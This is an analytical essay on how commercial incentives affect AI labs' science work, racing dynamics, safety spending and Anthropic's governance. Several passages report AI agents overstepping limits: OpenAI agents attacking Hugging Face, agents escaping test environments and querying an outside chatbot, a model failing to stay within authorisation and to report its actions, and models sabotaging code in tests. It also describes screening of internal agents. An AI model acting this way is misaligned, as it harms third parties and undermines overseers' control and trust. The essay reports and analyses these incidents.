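In July 2026 OpenAI offered free ChatGPT to 100,000 academic researchers. According to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), it soon received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 places, and chose the first 10,000 by lottery. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, each of which gives three people ChatGPT Plus for a year. University faculty and postdoctoral researchers in science, mathematics and engineering can apply if they have published recently. Students can presumably get access only as their collaborators.

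At $20 a month, 150,000 places for a year are worth $36 million, or about 0.07% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. The actual cost to OpenAI depends on how heavily people use them. The expense is small for OpenAI, but the places could still be valuable to a research group that can't afford subscriptions.

NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026) reports that about 20,000 researchers had joined the programme by November. To measure how useful it is, OpenAI analysed more than 580,000 scientific messages from 1,819 of these researchers and surveyed 251. Respondents estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI.

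That estimate is weak evidence. Researchers who find ChatGPT useful are more likely to join and to answer a survey, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers work on tasks with and without AI tools. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, though people may be no better at estimating how much time they save.

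### The AlphaFold team

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind started the project in 2018. In 2020, its second version dominated CASP, a blind test in which teams predict structures that other scientists have determined but not yet released. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

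In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other work, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind employees among them had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. DeepMind confirmed that it had moved researchers to projects based on its Gemini models and to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others went to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug company.

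Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said that for nine years the lab had organised teams around grand challenges with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved." DeepMind now also wants to build Gemini systems that help scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work. Its reason is therefore similar to OpenAI's, that a general model can do some of what used to need a separate team.

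In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Scientific American), Randolph reports that outside scientists were mostly unworried. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, thought the company had chosen protein folding because it offered a clear test of success. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. DeepMind's prediction server and its database of more than 200 million predicted structures remain open to the public, and scientists have used the predictions in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops.

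Moult also warned that a "whole string" of related problems remains. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. DeepMind had finished the task it set itself, and the remaining problems may be less attractive to a lab if they lack a clean public test like CASP. A charity or a university could also favour problems with such tests, since both like to know whether a project has worked.

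Commercial pressure shows most clearly in the move of two leading researchers from science to coding. Earlier in 2026 Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for his scientific work, and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler joined Code Strike, a Google team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Both then decided to leave for Anthropic, along with a third AlphaFold author, Alexander Pritzel. They may return to biology there, because Anthropic also sells AI tools to biologists.

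That explanation fits most of the team's moves less well. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of them happened more than a year earlier, and DeepMind listed several scientific fields among the areas people moved to. DeepMind appears to have finished a project, kept much of the staff on science and moved at least two of its best people to coding.

### Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's science into drugs. Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and DeepMind, and Isomorphic's first programmes focus on cancer, according to Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026). The drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly are partners. Their deals, announced in January 2024, together included $82.5 million up front and up to about $2.9 billion more if the research reached agreed milestones.

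Exame also reports that the US drug regulator approved a first human trial of an Isomorphic compound in January 2026. It does not name the compound, so the approval is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if the report is true, years of trials would normally follow before patients could buy the drug.

Selling science in this way can increase the money available for it. DeepMind could publish protein structures without testing any drugs, but somebody has to pay for the chemistry, safety studies and clinical trials needed to develop one. Drug companies will pay for that work on cancer, where the market is large and a good drug would be valuable by almost any standard.

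Outside scientists have had less access to each new system. DeepMind let anyone use AlphaFold 2, including companies. It developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic, and in May 2024 made it available only through a website with daily limits and a ban on commercial use. Six months later, after many scientists objected, DeepMind released the code for academic use. In February 2026 Isomorphic described a newer system, which it kept private and says is much better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how possible drugs bind to proteins.

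That is one of the problems Moult described as unsolved, and a solution would be worth a lot to a drug company. Academic groups have built open alternatives to AlphaFold 3, so researchers aren't shut out of the field, but they can't easily check or build on Isomorphic's newest work. Commercial interest helped fund Isomorphic's science and also made it less public.

### Anthropic's science and health programmes

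Anthropic has had no comparable break-up. It launched its AI for Science programme in May 2025, offering researchers up to $20,000 in credits for work in biology and the life sciences, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers spend the credits on the API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. At Anthropic's average margin for the first half of 2026, $20,000 of credits would cost it about $3,000 in computing. Anthropic has not published how many grants it has made, so the programme's total size is unknown.

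Most of Anthropic's later offers to scientists and hospitals have been commercial. In October 2025 it introduced Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to laboratory software and scientific databases. Claude for Healthcare, introduced in January 2026, helps hospitals and insurers with tasks such as checking whether a treatment qualifies for coverage. Claude Science, for biology and drug discovery, followed later in 2026. Anthropic's own laboratory and its free speed-ups for biology software also date from that year.

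Anthropic started all of these while its coding business was growing very fast, which is evidence against absolute crowding out, at least by comparison with a lab that never had that revenue. Relative crowding out is harder to rule out. Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so a science programme that tripled its compute over that year would still have ended up with a smaller share.

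Classifying a product as "health work" reveals little about how much it benefits patients, because the paying customer is often someone else. Software that settles insurance claims faster may save a hospital money and get a patient treated sooner, but it could also help an insurer refuse claims more cheaply.

### What people use the models for

People get help from ordinary chatbots as well as from the labs' science teams and special products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, used software to sort messages by topic so that no person had to read them. The study covered only consumer accounts, not business plans or the API.

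Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7%, compared with only 4.2% for computer programming. The study had no category for science as a whole. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so the first two shares correspond to about 1.8 billion weekly messages on learning and 1 billion on health and related topics. When OpenAI launched a health feature in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people asked health or wellness questions each week.

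No charity runs an education or health service that people use this often. Most of these users pay nothing, which supports the view that commercial models can provide large benefits as a by-product. But the counts don't show whether the answers were right, and a message about skin cream counts as much as one about chest pain. Some of the tutoring will have been students having a chatbot do their homework.

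Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to a US government list of job tasks. In the September 2025 edition, which used conversations from August, coding accounted for 36% of use. Educational tasks had risen from 9.3% to 12.4% since the start of the year, and scientific tasks from 6.3% to 7.2%. Anthropic has published later editions, so these shares are dated. They also describe the subject of a conversation rather than the user's job, so a pupil's question about cells may count as science.

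Both sources count conversations or messages, so they don't measure how much compute each use receives. Suppose ChatGPT handles 100 requests, including 6 about health and 4 for coding. Each coding request starts an agent that uses 100 times as much compute as an ordinary answer, and all the other requests get ordinary answers. Coding then takes 81% of the compute and health takes 1.2%, even though people asked about health more often. The imbalance may be harmless if short answers are enough for people with health questions. It would matter if a patient with a rare disease couldn't afford an agent that would help by spending hours reading research papers.

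### Industry's influence on research topics

Companies can also affect science by changing what researchers study. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people who completed an AI PhD in 2020 went to work in industry, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The three researchers worried that universities and governments would lack the staff, data and computing power to develop alternatives in the public interest or to check companies' claims.

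*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used software to identify the topics of AI preprints, then compared papers involving companies with those from universities. It found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in the years before the study. Company papers covered a narrower range and had more influence on later work. They concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and dealt less with applications such as health and with AI's effects on society.

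This is the closest historical evidence that industry may draw research away from beneficial applications. It isn't proof, because companies and universities may have divided the work, with a company developing a better general method, for example, and a university testing it in hospitals. Companies' influence would be harmful if it led university researchers to give up useful work, for instance because journals and funders preferred large models. That is plausible, since the study found that company research attracted more citations, but the study did not follow individual researchers who changed topics.

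The comparison is also old. In 2020 researchers commonly trained a separate model for each job, so a narrow range of methods more often meant a narrow range of uses. Now one kind of model can write software, analyse genes and prove theorems, so research could use fewer methods and still have more applications. GPT-Rosalind is a small example. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. The index and the 2023 study use different measures, but the index's figures suggest that companies' dominance has continued. They don't show whether research on health or other beneficial uses has shrunk.

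### What kind of crowding out each case could show

| Case | Outcome | What outsiders can use | Crowding out it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Science | Mostly absorbed | OpenAI's general models and published results | Absolute, if its researchers now do less science in total; otherwise relative at most |
| Prism | Product displaced, some features absorbed | The Codex app and free plugins | Absolute, for free scientific writing tools |
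| GPT-Rosalind | Continued and expanded | The paid model, if approved; free access for some biodefence work | Relative only, unless it replaced a larger effort |
| AlphaFold team | Finished, with some people displaced | The database, the server and outside versions | Absolute, for the time of researchers who moved to coding |
| Isomorphic Labs | Spun out | Published papers; partners get more | Little in resources, though open access has narrowed |
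| Anthropic's programmes | Newly created or expanded | Credits, free software and paid products | Relative, if coding grew faster |

The clearest losses are Prism and the time that Jumper and Adler spent on coding. Both are small compared with what the labs now spend on models that scientists can use. Science could have lost much more in relative terms, since coding and office work have grown so quickly, but that loss would be hard to see.

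OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish how much compute they use for each application. A single training run serves many uses, so dividing it among them would take some judgment. But Anthropic's estimate for safety research shows that a lab can produce such a figure. A similar estimate for science and health, with a clear rule for dividing shared training, would show within a year or two whether their share was falling.

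## Whether a lab can afford restraint when rivals do not show it

Caution takes up a lab's time as well as its chips. A lab that decides to build, limit or forgo a product because of its effect on risk often ends up with a later or weaker model than it could have sold. In the meantime, customers can buy from a rival that makes no such choice. Hindustan Times reports that some analysts doubt any leading lab would slow down if its competitors could gain from the delay.

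### The race as a two-lab game

This argument has the structure of a simple game. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff, the second is Lab B's, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant choice, and the same is true for B. Both labs race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still release models as fast as possible.

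Now suppose customers, insurers or regulators give a bonus *b* to any lab that shows restraint. If its rival also shows restraint, a lab gets 3 + *b* for restraint and 4 for racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 + *b* for restraint and 2 for racing. Restraint is the better choice in both cases once *b* is above 1.

A regulator could give the bonus to every careful lab, but a customer who wants the safest supplier would give it only to a lab that is more careful than its competitor. If only a lab that restrains alone gets the bonus, a lab with a careful rival still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by also showing restraint. With *b* above 1, one lab will probably restrain while the other races, so safety becomes a market niche. Insurers could reward all careful labs with lower premiums, but probably not for the worst risks, since Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe might be too large for the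 whole insurance industry to cover.

Labs also compete repeatedly. Suppose each lab holds back until it sees the other race, then races forever. If a payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as one today, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Racing first brings 4 now and 2 in every later period, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is ½ or more, which a patient lab would easily meet. But this works only if each lab can see whether the other is racing, and a lab that expects to win decisively within a year may care little about what happens afterwards.

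### "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied that kind of decisive contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

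With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can just overtake it by choosing *s* − Δ. The follower prefers this to losing if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

So the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without being overtaken. If each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

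The main result is that more teams and more enmity can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities also adds to the danger. For instance, if *e* is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third, so teams that know both capabilities face an average disaster risk of 67%. Teams that know neither would each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk.

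Real labs react to news about each other's capabilities. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours about what Anthropic's models had done. Capability demonstrations may therefore speed up the race as well as attract investors. But the repeated game sustains restraint only if labs can observe each other's conduct, so secrecy isn't a simple remedy. The most useful disclosures would let rivals see how careful a lab is without revealing how close they are to catching up.

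The model leaves out most of what makes it possible for a lab to show restraint when its rivals don't. Labs sell products every day, and an accident far short of a catastrophe can drive customers away. Some safety work also improves the AI system, so it doesn't always slow a lab down.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

One of Anthropic's company values is a "race to the top" on safety. The company argues that all developers are responsible for making their systems safe and reliable, and that customers want such systems. If a careful lab sells well, it shows that care is commercially possible, and competitors have to raise their standards to keep up. This works only if the lab is near the frontier, because customers won't hold competitors to the standards of a company whose models they don't want, and because some dangers appear only in the most capable models. In terms of the game, Anthropic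 is betting that the bonus for restraint is large or that its example can increase it.

Rivals have adopted some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes all three as policies for monitoring dangers and responding to them as models improve. Imitation probably explains part of this, but the British government was also urging labs to adopt such policies in autumn 2023, so they might have appeared anyway.

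The objection to restraint is that Anthropic can set an example only if it keeps up with its rivals. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that its revenue depends on new models and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

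Since the essay, Anthropic has held that slowing down has to be collective. Bloomberg reported that Amodei had promised to slow work on the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times. But in thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own and will pace development only if the whole industry does. In June it had argued that "it would be good for the world to have the option to slow", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies later asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible, in a letter that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. A company that believed it was in the two-lab game might take these positions, but so might one that had no intention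 of slowing down and expected no agreement.

Anthropic's success has also sped up the race. It helped persuade OpenAI to drop its side projects and build competing products for programmers and businesses. Rivals have evidently copied Anthropic's products at least as eagerly as its safety policies. Whether Anthropic's example has made the world safer depends on what the other labs would have done without it. They might have developed coding agents only a little later.

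### Four decisions to hold back

The labs did accept some delays in 2026.

| Decision | What came before it | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks of training aimed at products; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments and halts external cyber evaluations, August | The discovery that its agents had broken out of a test environment | Several weeks of that work |
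| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | An agent escaped a secure test environment and queried an outside chatbot | Further training of that model, which it decided not to resume, and a delay to others |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Disappointing internal tests | A release planned for October |

Ghaffary connects the first pause to the Hugging Face attack in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and OpenAI gave the dates in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

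Three of the four decisions directly followed an incident. The labs were also under unusual public pressure. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI in two months, and OpenAI had to apologise for breaches of Australian government websites. In the game, an incident acts like a temporary penalty for racing, which has the same effect as a bonus for restraint. If the penalty fades as attention declines, the model predicts short pauses that end before the next incident. OpenAI did resume its largest run within weeks of the July attack.

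But a conscientious lab would also stop after an escape. The escape has revealed an unknown fault, and it makes sense to repair it before starting again. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer. The timing alone doesn't show whether a lab has learned something or is embarrassed.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI withheld it over test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done. But few companies would want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the decision was partly ordinary quality control. The strongest example of restraint before an incident is probably Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April.

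Labs seem able to absorb short pauses. If a lab is six months ahead of its rivals, a two-week pause uses up about a thirteenth of its lead, while a six-month pause uses up all of it. A lab that is short of capacity can use its chips to serve customers while training is paused, so it loses progress but may gain revenue. Withholding a finished model costs more, because the lab has already paid to train it. OpenAI's revenue shortfall in November may be partly due to the missing flagship model.

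Investors' reactions also constrain labs. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in market value on 14 and 15 September, after Amodei's essay, as traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Hindustan Times attributes the recovery partly to Amodei and Altman, who stressed that pacing would not mean investing less. Both had a strong reason to say so, because they were trying to attract investors at the time. The recovery suggests that investors will tolerate caution more readily if the spending continues.

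Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the labs' calls for caution were aimed at investors, and that presenting themselves as the safest choice could help the largest labs keep out smaller competitors. This could explain the public statements, but it explains the abandoned training and the shelved release less well, because a lab can call for caution without giving up a product.

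### A weaker pledge and a disputed team

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is.

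OpenAI had already moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The weaker pledge has a reasonable defence. If a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones continue, and the world may be no safer. A promise that a company would break under pressure also misleads people who rely on it. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular reports on risk when it made the change. But a pledge to pause is most useful when a lab has no lead, because that is when it is most tempted to continue, and Anthropic removed the obligation in just those cases. Its August pause shows that it will still stop some work voluntarily, although pausing certain training environments is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development.

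OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety staff is harder to judge. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had now made its safety organisation report to a research leader twice in less than two years. The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe.

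OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts agree on much of the arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate dangers and nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is mostly about whether staff spread across the company in this way still count as a team.

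The change could matter even if OpenAI's description is accurate. A single team can notice that a model is moderately dangerous in several ways, which separate specialists might miss, and a leader in charge of both research and safety has a conflict of interest when the two disagree. But safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model may find problems earlier. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reorganisation, and Jain explained the decision publicly. The shelving is decent evidence that safety concerns could still stop a release, so the reorganisation is weaker evidence of yielding than Anthropic's changed pledge.

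### Safety's share of the computing power

Spending is another way to measure a lab's priorities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposed compute allocation as one of three things that labs should report to the public. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research during one week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead takes the 12% to be the part of all research compute that AI-driven research used, but Soni's reading matches the other reports.)

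Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware. If 6% of that went to safety, safety spending was about $360 million, or 2% of revenue in the same period. This figure is rough because one week may not be typical and the two categories may not match.

The true share for safety is probably higher than 6%, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it advanced both equally. Measuring compute also understates research that depends mostly on people's expertise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. Interpreting a model's internal workings, for example, may take a researcher months but relatively few chips. A count of staff and money would help, but the draft prospectus that Reuters saw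 gave no amount for safety. In it, the company told investors that the returns on safety work are unclear and that it has to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety.

Nobody knows what share of its compute a lab should spend on safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team within a year. A small share that a lab reports every few months would be more useful than a large one that it promises once, especially if outsiders could see whether the share fell when a rival released a better model.

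### Which dangers the labs study

Commercial pressure can also influence which safety work a lab funds. Delaney and colleagues examined 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and asked whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

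The most common topic, covered by 39% of the papers, was better use of human feedback in training. This work reduces harmful answers and also makes chatbots much more helpful, so a lab would pay for it even if it cared only about sales. Another 24% were about understanding models' internal workings, which has a weaker commercial case. Anthropic wrote most of those. No papers were mainly about dangerous interactions between AI systems or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

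Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at what happens after release as well. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and an AI model to identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They also searched the full set for terms linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and false answers.

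Only 67 of 1,527 company papers (about 4%) matched, adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked at the companies. Just six concerned behaviour such as flattery or persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products cause harm, since it could be used against them in court or by regulators.

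The study doesn't support the claim in AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, that 96% of companies' safety outputs stop at concerns that arise before deployment. The remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just their safety papers. The study also gives the proportion of keyword-matched papers on each risk that count as safety research. If those proportions hold for the companies, about 32 of their 255 safety papers, or one in eight, matched the keywords. The share that stops before deployment is therefore probably below 90%, and lower still if the keywords missed relevant work.

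About 6% of the universities' papers matched, only slightly more than the companies' 4%, although universities have no chatbot to protect. So commercial incentives can't explain most of the neglect. Academics may avoid these topics because they can't get the companies' records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that directs attention to extreme future risks. Incentives may matter more on particular subjects, such as medical uses, on which universities published 53 papers and companies nine. That gap is much larger than the overall difference in output would explain.

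OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how a gap between research and release decisions can affect a product. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but admitted that this work was not yet part of its deployment process and that it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Publishing more papers would have helped only if the people deciding on releases had used them.

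Delaney and colleagues' 2024 predictions have had mixed results. They expected companies to keep neglecting experiments that deliberately produce misbehaving models, because the findings could alarm customers and invite regulation, though they thought Anthropic might be an exception. Anthropic has since reported controlled tests in which its models sabotaged code and assisted fraud, and it later described such risks to investors. Delaney and colleagues also expected more work on controlling untrustworthy models if outside researchers showed it was promising. By August 2026, Anthropic was screening every action of about 30,000 internal agents before it took effect, and blocking about one decision in 47,000. This screening protects Anthropic's own systems, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for it.

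Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would continue to neglect interactions between AI systems, partly because it would be hard to know whose system to blame for an accident. Strauss and colleagues found that research on the safety of agents was still "notably absent" up to March 2025, although the two studies overlap in time and share some data. Hundreds of agents, all belonging to OpenAI, later attacked Hugging Face together. It was clear which company was responsible, and OpenAI now has a much stronger reason to study how its agents behave in groups.

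## Company structures, agreements and public funding meant to protect beneficial work

After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a lab has an obvious reason to be careful. It has much less reason to prepare for a danger nobody has seen yet, or to develop a treatment for people who can't pay. Companies, governments and donors have tried several ways to encourage this work. Some change who controls a lab or what rival labs promise, while others only provide funding.

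### What directors of a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose, according to Financial Express. Willison (2026) quotes that purpose from the company's certificate of incorporation: "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". It doesn't mention medicine or science, or set an amount to spend on them.

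Directors of an ordinary company can also turn down a profitable product, but they usually have to argue that the company will gain in the long run, perhaps through a better reputation. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't need that argument. They could give clinics a free diagnostic tool that will never make money and defend the decision by citing the benefit to patients. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even if this lowers the value of its shares in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

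However, the law doesn't set weights for the three interests, so directors who favour shareholders nearly every time can still claim to have balanced them. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and reached a result that some person of sound judgment could approve.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so patients who might have benefited from an abandoned project can't. In a listed company, shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a charity or a university endowment could afford. Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue.

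Public benefit status therefore protects directors who want to do beneficial work but puts little pressure on those who don't. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that the status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The shares later sold above their original price range, so any discount was too small to spoil the sale, but nobody knows what investors would have paid for shares in an ordinary company with the same accounts.

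### Who controls Anthropic

Because the law leaves so much to directors, it matters who appoints them. Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from ownership.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of ordinary votes in total |
| F | The seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | A single share with 50.1% of ordinary votes |
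| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters only |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them |

Each remaining founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so four people can decide how to cast the 50.1%. Based on the holdings Financial Express lists, the founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly 13% of the shares outstanding. The Class F share gives them a majority of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

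The founders' share lapses about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times. The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* To replace most of the directors, an investor would have to win at least two annual elections.

The trust is the main check on the founders. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and no financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms that, at the time of the listing, the trust held the share that elects a majority of the board.

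Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release, but Dario Amodei wants to release it. The trustees can't dismiss him or give him orders, but they can replace their four directors with people who share their view. Those four can outvote the other three to delay the release or appoint a new chief executive. The founders can't use the Class F share to prevent this, because it doesn't count in elections for the trust's seats.

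But the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees vote on such matters with Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An override has some merit, because trustees can make terrible decisions and the public doesn't elect them, but it makes the trust's power over the founders depend on the employees' support.

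### Whether this protects the mission or the founders

The case for founder control is that shareholders can't force the company to put profit first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the draft prospectus and warns that its structure may lead to decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance". Seven people with a vote each are also a better safeguard than one controlling founder, at least while they are willing to disagree with each other.

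OpenAI's history shows why Anthropic might want such protection. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no duty to increase profits, used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares pressed for his return, and that he was back within five days. Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors at the time that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic.

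He was probably right about outside investors, who have no votes that could reverse a decision by the trust. But employees helped defeat OpenAI's board after it tried to restrain the chief executive, and Anthropic's employees may have a formal vote on reversing the trust's decisions. Weighting that vote by charitable pledges gives more say to people who have given up some of their own wealth. They still have some financial motive, because a higher share price also means more money for the charities they chose.

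Critics say the structure mostly protects the founders. In the Los Angeles Times, Michael Hiltzik describes their control as "designed to be impregnable" and points out that nobody knows what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic has also used an exemption for controlled companies to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, which would normally include only independent directors.

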